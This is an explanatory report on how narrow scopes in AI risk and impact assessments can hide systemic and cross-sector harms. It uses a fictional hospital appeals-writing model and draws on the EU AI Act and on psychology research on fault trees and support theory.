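# How the scope of expert risk assessments can hide systemic effects of AI

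## What does a risk assessment's scope decide?

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with a system or project, how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. An impact assessment is a structured account, usually written before deployment, of how a system or project will affect people and their surroundings. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) makes the usual distinction between them. Organisations use a risk assessment to identify dangers such as bias, privacy breaches, misuse and reputational damage, and an impact assessment to anticipate wider effects on the environment, equality or human rights. In practice the two overlap considerably, and both need a scope, meaning the harms, people, sectors, places and period that the assessors have agreed to consider.

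In the general risk-management guidelines of ISO (2018), the international standards body, an organisation settles scope, context and criteria before it starts the risk assessment itself, which consists of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. The choice of scope therefore excludes some risks before anyone tries to identify them. The assessors can widen the scope later, but only if someone notices a reason to.

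### Who asks for an assessment

Scope depends heavily on who wants the assessment and why. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, compares five established kinds of assessment. City planners commission fiscal impact assessments to learn how a new development will affect the local budget. US permitting agencies rely on environmental impact assessments for building projects that receive federal money or cross state lines. Companies hire outside firms to examine their effects on human rights. European law requires companies that collect personal data to assess the risks to people's rights. US federal agencies write their own privacy assessments.

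One of the institute's cases shows how much an assessment's purpose decides. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large mixed-use development, and the city's planners hired a consultancy to assess it. The consultants expressed the effects on schools, street safety and jobs as changes in the city's budget. This made very different effects comparable, but it also meant that an effect counted only to the extent that it cost or earned the city money.

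Most guidance on AI leaves the scope to the organisation that builds or uses the system. The ISO (2025) standard on AI impact assessment is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and it covers effects on individuals, groups and society. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) is for government teams, each assessing the one use of AI it is working on.

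The European Union's AI Act fixes part of the scope in law. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, public bodies and private providers of public services will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many such systems. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Recital 96* counts healthcare among those services and extends the duty to certain uses by banks and insurers. *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which categories of people the use is likely to affect, and what specific harms they may suffer. The deployer must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs.

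### An example: the appeals model

In a fictional case, a group of American hospitals deploys a language model, software that writes text on request, to draft patients' appeals when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Before the launch, the hospitals assess the model for accuracy (whether the letters get the medical facts and policy terms right) and privacy (whether patients' records stay confidential). The model does well on both. The assessment does not cover the load that the extra appeals will put on insurers and on the courts that hear some of the disputes.

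The hospitals are invented, but the setting is real. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, describes insurers that use AI to refuse care and patients who can use it to appeal. Hospitals and physicians want such tools too. According to HFMA's *Denials Management*, their initial denial rate rose from 11.41% in 2024 to 11.65% in the first eleven months of 2025, and some now talk of using AI to draft appeal letters. The number of appeals could increase a lot, because fewer than 1% of patients appeal a denied claim, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

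More appeals need not be bad. KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* summarises an analysis in which independent reviewers overturned between 30% and 78% of the refusals that reached them. Patients who appeal that far probably have stronger cases than most, so the figures are a poor guide to refusals in general, but some patients are clearly losing money or treatment they should have had. Effects outside an assessment's scope may be harmful, beneficial or both, and the objection to a narrow scope is that nobody finds out which.

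Data & Society point out that an algorithmic system can do harm both when it fails to work as specified and when it works exactly as specified. The load on insurers and courts is the second kind of harm, because the better the letters are, the more patients will want one. Hospitals therefore cannot detect this load by testing the letters for accuracy, however carefully they do it.

### Five lines of scope

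Assessors define a scope by choosing five things: the kinds of harm, the affected people, the sectors, the time span and the unit assessed. The hospitals might define theirs like this.

| Line | Inside the hospitals' scope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | Errors in letters, leaks of records | Delay, the cost of handling appeals |
| Affected people | Patients who use the model | Other patients in the same queue, insurers' staff |
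| Sectors | Healthcare | Insurance, the courts |
| Time span | The first year of use | Later years, after insurers have adapted |
| Unit assessed | One product in these hospitals | All appeal-writing tools together |

Few assessors would find any single row unreasonable. The hospitals know their own patients and product but have no access to an insurer's files.

Assessors tend to count a system's users as the people it affects, because they can find users and ask them questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats forecasting societal impacts as a central goal of risk assessment and calls for attention to people whom such research under-represents, including an estimated 6.8 billion who do not use generative AI. Different impacts also come into focus depending on when the assessment takes place, as Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) observe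 in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, and most assessors do their work before the system exists in the world.

Outsiders are most likely to overlook the choice of unit to assess, which may be a model, a product that contains the model, or all deployments together. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "system" only for a model within an application, and examines evaluations of models apart from any deployment. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) also considers the system's impact on people, and argues that auditors should start from outcomes, for which data mostly do not exist yet. A hospital may therefore learn little about its product from a sound result about the model, and a judge may learn nothing from that result about next year's caseload.

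### What makes an effect systemic

Financial regulators defined systemic risk well before AI lawyers needed a definition. After the crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board how to tell which institutions and markets matter to the whole financial system. Their answer, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, the part that produces goods and jobs. A fall in share prices qualifies if it weakens banks so much that they stop lending, but not if it merely makes people poorer.

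The definition reflects institutions' incentives. Each institution has reason to manage its own risk and return, but not to account for the harm its risk-taking does to others, which economists call a negative externality. An institution's size is also not a reliable guide to its systemic importance, because institutions can be "individually small but collectively significant" when they get into distress at the same time.

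The EU's AI Act instead ties systemic risk to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task in many settings. *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build on it.

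The financial definition covers the breakdown of a system, which in principle any institution or market may cause, whereas the Act requires the cause to be a capability of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think this requirement is a mistake. On the reading of the Act they find most plausible, a risk that is about equally high in older and newer models is not systemic, however high it is. They give the counterexample of software that makes fake nude images of real people, which has done grave damage without any frontier model. The Act's definition would probably exclude the appeals model too, because drafting a competent letter does not take the most advanced model. A flood of appeals could therefore stop the appeals process altogether and still not count as a systemic risk under the Act.

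Starting an assessment from the model has some merit, though. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that a model's dangerous capabilities pass to every system built on it, and that no single application reveals them. An assessor who looked only at a model's use in hospitals would not learn what else it can do.

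The financial way of thinking is more useful for the question of scope. A systemic effect is an effect on a whole sector or society that arises from wide use or from links between systems, rather than from a single use. A cross-sector effect is a systemic effect that begins with a deployment in one sector and reaches people in another. One possible case is in dispute. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports insurers' studies that attribute higher costs to healthcare providers' AI billing tools, while the toolmakers blame the billing system itself. Both sides have money at stake, and assessing a billing tool's accuracy would not settle the dispute.

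Finally, a joint effect exists only when several deployments operate together. An insurer's staff can handle a few dozen extra appeals from one hospital, but they may not be able to keep up if every hospital sends that many, and no hospital's own figures will show the problem.

### How an assessment can miss an effect

Sometimes nobody lists the effect at all. Under Article 27, the deployer names the groups that its system is likely to affect, and then the harms to those groups, so a deployer that misses a group can easily miss the harms to it as well. If a team does not think of patients at other hospitals, whose appeals will now wait longer, nothing in the remaining steps will prompt it to consider the delay.

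An effect can also fall into a catch-all category, such as "all other problems" at the end of a list. This category makes the list formally complete, but assessors may give it far less weight than its contents deserve. Psychologists have studied this tendency with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Some catch-all category is unavoidable because, as Data & Society concede, any list of impacts will be incomplete. They regard how complete a list needs to be as the open question.

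An effect can also go unnoticed when several assessments each cover part of it and nobody combines them. Watkins and colleagues write that impact assessments deal poorly with harms that arise from several separately managed systems. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, attribute the problem to limited visibility. The firm that supplies a model, the developer who builds a product on it and the person who uses the product each control one part, and typically nobody observes the whole. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. The example involves only one product, and it shows how such an effect could arise without measuring how often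 it does. Existing rules on incident reporting have the same gap. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism in the jurisdictions they studied for adding together related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

These failures need different fixes. A longer list would help with an effect that nobody had thought of, but it wouldn't help if each hospital listed "load on insurers", looked at its own few dozen letters and truthfully wrote "negligible".

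### Open and unnoticed exclusions

A risk assessment can leave something out without hiding it by stating the omission. If the hospitals write on the first page that they have not considered insurers or courts, a regulator knows what still needs to be assessed and can ask someone else to do it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* states that it excludes deployed systems because they need evaluations specific to their context.

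If the hospitals' report describes the model only as "low risk", most readers will assume the phrase covers more than accuracy and privacy. The limits may appear in an appendix but be left out of a board paper or press release that quotes the words "low risk". An exclusion can also be hidden in a definition, which is the core of Hacker and colleagues' complaint about the AI Act. They accept that a legislature may confine duties to certain models, to spare small firms or to draw a clear line, but they object to wording that implies other models cannot cause systemic risk.

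### The claim under test

The claim is that narrow scopes reliably cause experts to miss effects that spread across sectors or appear only when many deployments are considered together. "Cause" means that the same experts would have found the effect, or given it more weight, with a wider scope. "Reliably" means that this happens regularly and in more than one field.

Several findings would count against the claim that a narrow scope can hide systemic effects. Experts might notice what a list omits and correct for it unprompted. Assessors with broad scopes might miss the same effects about as often, which would mean the cause was poor foresight or incentives rather than scope. Some other body, such as an insurance regulator who watches the total number of appeals, might routinely catch what the separate assessments leave out. An effect that the hospitals openly excluded and somebody else then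 examined does not support the claim.

The evidence also has a selection bias. Governments hold inquiries after disasters but not into narrow assessments that turned out to be good enough, so even a damning collection of inquiries cannot show how often narrow scopes fail.

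## Do people notice what a list of possible failures leaves out?

Psychologists can study what people overlook by deleting some causes from a list and comparing the judgements of people who see the full list with those of people who see the short one. Anyone who notices that causes are missing should put more weight on the catch-all category at the end of the short list. Later work builds on the experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012).

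Engineers use fault trees for systems that are too new to have much of an accident record. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for nuclear waste buried in a salt deposit. The release of radioactive material is at the top, and the ways this could happen, such as a meteorite, a volcano or groundwater, are below it. The groundwater branch divides further into events that could let the water carry material out, such as accidental drilling or a badly sealed mine shaft. Somebody has to decide which branches to draw before anyone can estimate a probability, and that person relies on what the paper calls "educated intuition".

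### The car that would not start

Fischhoff and colleagues chose a more familiar event, a car that fails to start and delays a trip by at least a minute. Their full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Specific causes were listed under the branches, such as headlights left on or a transmission not in park. A seventh branch was labeled "All Other Problems". Participants divided 100 imagined delayed trips among the branches.

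Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree that lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one that lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers did not mention the pruning, but they told every group that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

Out of every 100 failures, the students who saw the full tree attributed an average of 19.5 to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to the catch-all category. If a tree has no branches for the first three, their failures belong in the catch-all category, which should then total 46.8. The students who saw that tree put only 14.0 there. Of the roughly 39 failures whose branches were missing, they moved only about 6 to the catch-all category and added the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

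The table gives the catch-all category's share of every 100 failures for each comparison, including a later one with garage mechanics.

| Group | Branches pruned | Share with the full tree | Share it should have reached | Share it did reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

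The first row is very close to what we would see if the students had completely forgotten the missing branches. If we delete those three branches from the full-tree averages and scale the other four up to 100, the catch-all category comes to 12.8 and the battery to 43.2, while the students' actual averages were 14.0 and 43.2. In the second row, the students did somewhat better than if they had forgotten the missing branches (22.7 against 16.7), but still fell far short of 61.1.

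Dividing 100 failures among branches is an artificial task, since a failure that does not go in one branch has to go in another. Slovic and colleagues briefly describe a second study that partly addressed this problem. It repeated the first result, and participants also estimated the overall likelihood that a car would fail to start. Those who had seen a pruned tree gave lower estimates than those who had seen the full one. This finding is closer to the concern about narrow scopes, because readers of an assessment mostly want to know the overall risk.

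### The mechanics

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

The averages suggest that the mechanics partly corrected for what the pruned tree left out. Their catch-all category needed to grow by 38.1 failures and grew by 15.5, about 41% of the required increase. The students who saw the same tree made about 16% of the required increase. The groups were small, so some of this difference may be luck.

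Even so, the mechanics whose tree had no ignition branch underestimated the missing causes by more than half. They must have known about ignition faults, because mechanics of similar experience who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all failures to ignition.

### More detail, or more branches

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the form of the tree without leaving anything out. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects on people's judgements. Splitting one branch into two had a clearer effect, with people giving the two halves more combined weight than the single branch.

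The headings therefore seem to matter more than the details listed under them. If the hospitals that use the appeals model add a dozen kinds of factual mistake under "errors in letters", readers will probably not become much more worried about errors. If the hospitals replace "effects on other institutions" with separate headings for insurers and courts, readers will probably take those effects more seriously, although the effects are the same. An assessor could split a harm into several headings to make it look larger, so a longer list of headings is not automatically more accurate. Psychologists later studied this kind of change as "unpacking", which means replacing a general description of an event with a list of the specific ways it could happen.

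### Why the catch-all category stays too small

Psychologists have mainly considered three explanations for the pruning result: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Some explanations imply that people are simply making a mistake, and others that they are responding fairly reasonably to an odd diagram.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because common things are usually easier to remember, but drama and news coverage distort it. In studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide and stroke to be about equally common causes of death, though strokes killed about 11 times as many people. By this reasoning, the label "ignition system" in the fault tree brings ignition faults to mind, while "all other problems" brings almost nothing to mind.

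It can be ambiguous which category a cause belongs in. If the list has no ignition category, someone may put a worn spark plug under a remaining category, such as "other engine problems". Hirt and Castellan (1988) examined whether people redefine the remaining categories in this way when others are removed. If they do, the catch-all category is small because people have put its contents elsewhere, not because they have forgotten them.

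People may find the tree credible, assuming that whoever drew it included all the important causes and that anything left out must be minor. If so, they would be making a sensible inference about a competent author, and the experimenters would simply have misled them.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested credibility, availability and ambiguity as explanations for the underestimate. They tested credibility by varying how believable the cover story was, isolated availability by separately observing how people generated causes, and assessed ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity added to the error whenever the designer of a tree could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility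 caused none of the underestimate.

The averages from the car experiment fit a mixture of people forgetting the missing branches and refiling their problems under the remaining ones. In the tree that left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery, fuel and engine branches all grew by a similar factor, between 1.5 and 1.6, as they would if people had only forgotten what was missing. In the other pruned tree, ignition grew by a factor of 2.4 and the starting system by 1.8, but mischief grew by only 1.4. People probably refiled some problems there, since a flat battery is easier to file under ignition than under mischief.

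Refiling is the less serious failure for a risk assessment. If the hospitals have no heading for delay and someone records it under "reputational damage", the delay is mislabelled, but somebody has at least considered it. Credibility may also matter more outside the laboratory than Russo and Kolzow's result suggests, because a hospital's board has much more reason to trust the staff who wrote its assessment than students have to trust a diagram a psychologist has just handed them.

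Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose a fourth explanation. They suspect that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little for the real differences. The answers then depend on the number of events listed. An equal share of 100 failures is about 14 when there are seven categories and 25 when there are four. This would explain why splitting a branch makes it look more important, since the two halves start with two equal shares and the unsplit branch starts with one.

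The pull towards equal shares probably explains only a minor part of the pruning result, though. The students' averages allow a rough calculation. Suppose that every answer is a weighted average of an equal share and what the person believes. With the full tree, the students gave mischief just 5.1 failures, so the equal share of 14.3 had a weight of at most about 0.36. Pruning three branches replaces four equal shares, 57 failures in all, with a single share of 25. That is a drop of 32, so with a weight of 0.36 the pull would lower the catch-all category by 11 or 12 at most, from 46.8 to about 35. The students gave it 14.0, so something else must explain most of the shortfall, and availability is the best candidate.

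### Does expertise protect?

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that hospitality managers, who know their trade but seldom draw fault trees, made the same underestimate as the mechanics. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, compared people with different amounts of knowledge about a tree's subject. Those who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to correct fully for the omissions.

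Fox and Clemen's results fit this pattern. In two of their five studies, the bias towards equal shares weakened as people's knowledge of the subject increased. In another, they found the bias in leading experts in decision analysis, a field that teaches people how to assign probabilities to events, so training in the method evidently does not remove it.

Expertise therefore helps most with the subject a person knows. This is a problem for assessments with a narrow scope, because organisations usually choose assessors who know what is inside the scope. The mechanics were experts on the missing branches as well as on the ones they could see. The hospitals' assessors may know a great deal about medical letters and privacy but hardly anything about how an insurer staffs its appeals department or how a court schedules its hearings, so on those subjects they are closer to the students than to the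 mechanics.

Experts also need a particular kind of experience to notice an omission. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviews the psychology for engineers who judge whether a product is safe. In Strigini's view, experts are fairly good at spotting design errors, which usually leave cues they have learned to recognise, but omissions are harder to find. An expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of other trees for similar problems and what those trees typically lacked.

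Strigini says that acquiring that kind of judgement requires many earlier problems of the same type, some way of learning the right answers, and information relevant to those answers. A mechanic has most of this, since they can see whether the car starts after a repair. AI assessors are probably in a much worse position. Few will have seen many deployments of the same kind, and a team that approves a model may never hear about a backlog in another organisation the following year.

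Ofir's results and the mechanics' partial correction suggest that expertise gives some protection against the pruning bias. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysts as Deputy Director of Intelligence from 1993 to 1996, is more pessimistic in the foreword to Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He writes that expertise is no protection from common analytic pitfalls, which is too strong for the pruning bias, and that the confidence that comes with expertise can make the damage worse, which is plausible. In the same foreword, he also defends expertise as necessary but insufficient.

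### Asking for more causes

If people underrate the catch-all category because its contents do not come to mind, an obvious remedy is to ask them to think of some. When Dubé-Rioux and Russo asked managers to generate more causes, the managers underestimated the category less. Asking takes little effort, and nobody has to know beforehand what the list lacks.

Asking people to list more causes can lower the share they give the catch-all category, even though the exercise is meant to raise it. In one of Ofir's experiments, people who had generated only a few causes gave the category a larger share than people who had generated more. Ofir's explanation is that people also notice how hard the task feels, so someone who struggles to produce the last few causes may conclude that other problems must be rare.

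In two further experiments by Ofir, people who knew relatively little about the subject judged by how easy the recall felt, while people who knew more judged by what they had recalled. This difference may explain why the exercise helped the managers, who had experience to draw on. For the hospitals, it means that the people to ask about effects on insurers are those who have worked for insurers. A privacy officer asked to name ten such effects may think of three, struggle to find more, and take the difficulty as a sign that few others exist.

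### How far the results carry over to AI

The causes missing from the list in the car experiment were familiar ones, such as a flat battery. Participants only had to remember what they already knew, and they still did poorly. Assessors of a new technology may have a harder task, because it may have effects that nobody has yet described. Slovic and colleagues mention the pesticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered its side effects, and acid rain, which people were slow to connect with fossil-fuelled power even though coal-mining accidents were well known. Prompting could not have helped an assessor recall these effects before anyone had thought of them.

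In another respect the test was severe, because the experimenters removed half of the named branches, which accounted for between 39% and 53% of the failures in the students' own estimates. A sensible assessor leaves out the branches that look unimportant, and if they are unimportant, forgetting them does little harm. The results show that people fail to compensate for large omissions, but they don't show how often real assessments contain omissions that large.

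Fischhoff and colleagues also had no record of why cars actually fail to start. They compared the answers of people who saw the pruned tree with those of other people who saw the full one, so the experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent but not which group was nearer the truth. Students and mechanics disagreed considerably even about the full tree. Students attributed 14.4 failures in 100 to ignition, while mechanics attributed 24.8. Naming a branch may make people exaggerate it, in which case people who saw the full tree overstated some causes, and part of the apparent neglect among those who saw the pruned tree was a correction. The inconsistency is troubling for the scope of risk assessments whichever group was right. If the same experts would give a harm very different weights depending on whether a form has a line for it, whoever designs the form has a large influence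 on the result.

An AI assessment also requires a different kind of answer. The hospitals rate each harm separately instead of dividing 100 harms among headings, and many forms have no catch-all category to underrate. Unlike with the car, leaving an effect off such a form does not make the other harms look bigger. The effect just gets no rating. The second study is the best guide to this situation. In it, people who saw fewer branches thought failure of any kind was less likely.

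Strigini, who relies on much of the same research, warns that a selection from it favours a pessimistic view of human ability, and cautions against readily applying small experiments to particular experts. Strigini sees these experiments as useful mainly as counterexamples to the belief that expert intuition can generally be trusted. The pruning studies are good counterexamples, but they are much weaker evidence of how a given team of assessors will perform.

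The participants in the car experiment made their judgements alone, from memory, in one sitting. A panel that assesses an AI system can talk, look things up and call an insurer. If one member mentions the courts, that may be enough to put them on the list, and a search may turn up a similar case from another industry. The car experiment did not measure these advantages, which depend on somebody having a reason to look outside the scope. Fischhoff and colleagues told their participants outright that the named categories were probably incomplete and gave them a line for anything missing, which is more encouragement than many assessors get.

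Some systemic effects are outside the scope of this research. A fault tree for one car lists the ways that car can fail, so none of its branches can represent what happens when thousands of cars fail on the same cold morning.

None of the experiments described here used a list of AI risks. Researchers could test this directly by describing the appeals model to several panels of AI assessors. Half the panels would get a list of harms that includes delays at insurers and courts, and the other half would get the same list without those two items. Each panel would rate the overall risk and say what else it would want to investigate. To be fair to the panels, the researchers should let them discuss the case and search for information, and should recruit some people who know the insurance business and some who do not.

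## Does naming a harm change how likely it seems?

In one of the car studies, people who saw a tree with fewer branches gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start, even though only the description differed. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory around results like this. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If that is right, people may underestimate the probability of a harm that nobody names and overestimate that of a harm divided into many named parts.

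### How support theory works

In the theory, every hypothesis has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Support can come from data, such as a murder rate, or from a mere impression, such as how easily examples come to mind. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the rule that turns support into probability. If exactly one of A and B is true, a person judges the probability of A to be

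P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an assessor considers whether the appeals model will cause a serious backlog outside the hospitals this year. "No backlog" has 6 units of support and "a backlog outside the hospitals" has 2, so the assessor puts the chance of a backlog at 2/8, or 25%. The assessor then reads a longer description of the same event, "a backlog at an insurer, in the courts or anywhere else outside the hospitals". The mention of courts may bring new reasons to mind. If support for a backlog rises to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/9, or 33%.

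The theory's other main assumption is an inequality. If a hypothesis H consists of two parts, H1 and H2, that cannot both be true, then

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

In Koehler and colleagues' example, H is "homicide" and its parts are homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) names the two halves of the inequality separately. Implicit subadditivity means that people give a whole less support when its description doesn't list its parts. Explicit subadditivity means that people give the listed parts less support when judging them together than they give them in total when judging them one by one.

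Adding examples to a single line of an assessment form relies on implicit subadditivity, while giving each example its own line and rating also brings in explicit subadditivity. The evidence that separate lines raise the total is much stronger than the evidence that added examples raise the rating of a single line.

### Why separate judgements add up to too much

When people judge one of several possibilities, they lump all the others into a single catch-all alternative. Support theory implies that the others lose support as a result.

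Suppose the first serious backlog will appear in exactly one of four places: a hospital's appeals office, an insurer, an independent reviewer or a court. Each has 1 unit of support, so a consistent assessor would give each a 25% chance. Now suppose the assessor considers each place on its own and lumps the other three together, which halves their support from 3 to 1.5. Each place then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four estimates add up to 160%.

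Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, describes a 1995 study in which Redelmeier and colleagues asked physicians for the chances of various outcomes for a hypothetical patient with heart disease. The physicians' answers added up to 164% on average. Hill also describes a study by Tversky and Koehler in which people rated death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more likely than death from natural causes.

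Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern in 115 Stanford students and staff. They told participants that an imaginary student had taken a certain course and was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Only 7 participants gave the four majors probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The researchers had scattered the questions and changed the students' names so that nobody would feel obliged to make the answers add up. An assessor who fills in four adjacent rows of a form could notice the error more easily.

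Brenner and Koehler point out that when a question sets one named possibility against another, the two probabilities typically add up to about 100%. The total exceeds 100% when one side is a catch-all. A general tendency to favour whatever the question asks about would not explain this difference.

More evidence can increase the excess. In a murder story with five suspects, Koehler and colleagues gave people further information that made every suspect look guiltier. The probabilities people assigned then added up to a higher total, although only one suspect could have done it. The researchers suggest that when people consider a strong suspect, they think less carefully about who else is in the catch-all. Giving assessors a lot of alarming evidence about every harm on a list might have a similar effect.

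### The missing hunter

Search and rescue planners set an explicit scope by drawing a search area on a map. They divide the area into segments and give each one a probability. They also give a probability to "the rest of the world", where searchers will probably not look in the first stage. According to Hill, the most common reason searches take too long is that the person has left the search area and the planners have not extended it soon enough.

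Hill asked 32 men trained in search planning about a fictional deer hunter missing in the woods. They had spent an average of 13.5 years in search and rescue. Each first estimated the chance that the hunter was inside the search area and the chance that he was outside it. Half then rated five segments of the area, while the other half rated five ways he could have left it. Finally, everyone gave the two overall estimates again.

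| What the group rated in detail | First overall estimate | Sum of the five parts | Second overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five segments (hunter inside) | 81% | 107% | 85% |
| Five ways out (hunter outside) | 19% | 72% | 22% |

The sums were much higher than the first estimates, but the overall estimates hardly changed. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave estimates for the parts that added up to more than their first estimate of the whole, and only 11 then raised their estimate of the whole. Some of those 11 may have changed their answer just because they were asked again. Hill couldn't rule this out without a group that answered twice and rated no parts in between. Still, the two groups' estimates moved in opposite directions, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

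The more experienced planners did not seem less prone to revising their estimates upward. Eight of the 16 raised their overall estimate after rating the parts, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced planners, though a gap of this size could be chance.

The result of an AI assessment therefore depends heavily on how the ratings are used. If the hospitals add up separate ratings for insurers, reviewers and courts, they may get a far higher figure than if they ask for one overall judgement. Using the list only to prepare for an overall judgement may change little. We can't tell from Hill's study which figure would be more accurate, because the hunter was fictional.

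Giving the catch-all a low starting probability delays the search for what it contains. Search planners raise the probability of "the rest of the world" each time a search of the area finds nobody. Suppose one sweep of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. A planner who starts with a 20% chance that he is outside will reach 50% after two empty sweeps, while one who starts with 10% will still be at 47% after three.

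### Examples that make a harm seem less likely

Support theory predicts that listing an event's parts will either raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged. But in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference to people's judgements, while listing atypical ones lowered them. Rottenstreich had helped to develop support theory, so this was not just a dispute between rival camps.

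In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) describe their earlier finding that students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although both phrases cover the same deaths. The researchers' explanation is that "a natural cause" already makes people think of typical causes, such as heart disease, and that mentioning asthma and flu partly replaces those thoughts instead of adding to them.

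The experiment tested this on 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described an eight-year-old girl who loves her stuffed animals and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Some students read "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a typical example of a pet she might hate. Others read "horses or some other types of pets", which names an untypical one. Across all the scenarios, the average judgement was 56.2 without an example, 57.3 with a typical one and 44.6 with an untypical one. Students who had memorised a list containing the untypical example beforehand gave an average of 55.0, so having it in mind was not enough to lower the judgement unless it was also part of the question.

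The final analysis included only seven scenarios, and the evidence for the effect was weaker across scenarios than across students. There is also little evidence for support theory on this point. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that Rottenstreich and Tversky, who refined the theory in 1997, predicted implicit subadditivity in three cases and observed it in two. In one of those two, people judged "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than "not a guilty verdict". Many of them had probably not thought of a hung jury, so they learned something useful from the longer description.

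Whether an example raises the rating therefore depends on what the reader would have thought of without it. If the hospitals' form says "effects on other institutions, such as higher printing costs", assessors may rate the line lower than if it gave no example. If it mentions court delays, which people at a hospital may not think of themselves but may find quite plausible, the rating will probably go up. In Sloman and colleagues' later work, too, an untypical example raises the judgement if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the examples it displaces.

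In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai's *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* found that, overall, people gave a category a higher probability when the examples were more varied. One question described an Italian businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while a more varied version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Similar examples perhaps lead people to consider only part of the category. A form that illustrates "harms to society" with three kinds of privacy breach may therefore get a lower likelihood rating than one that mentions a privacy breach, a court backlog and lost jobs.

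Whether unpacking works can also depend on the form of the answer. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that people gave higher estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel when the description listed the components, but only if they answered in percentages rather than in metric tons. Tversky and Koehler likewise found less subadditivity in judgements of frequency than of probability. The hospitals might therefore get steadier answers by asking how many extra appeals an insurer will receive each month than by asking how likely an overload is.

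### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen call the pull towards equal shares "partition dependence". A partition divides all the possibilities into categories that do not overlap, and an event gets a larger starting share if it takes up more of those categories.

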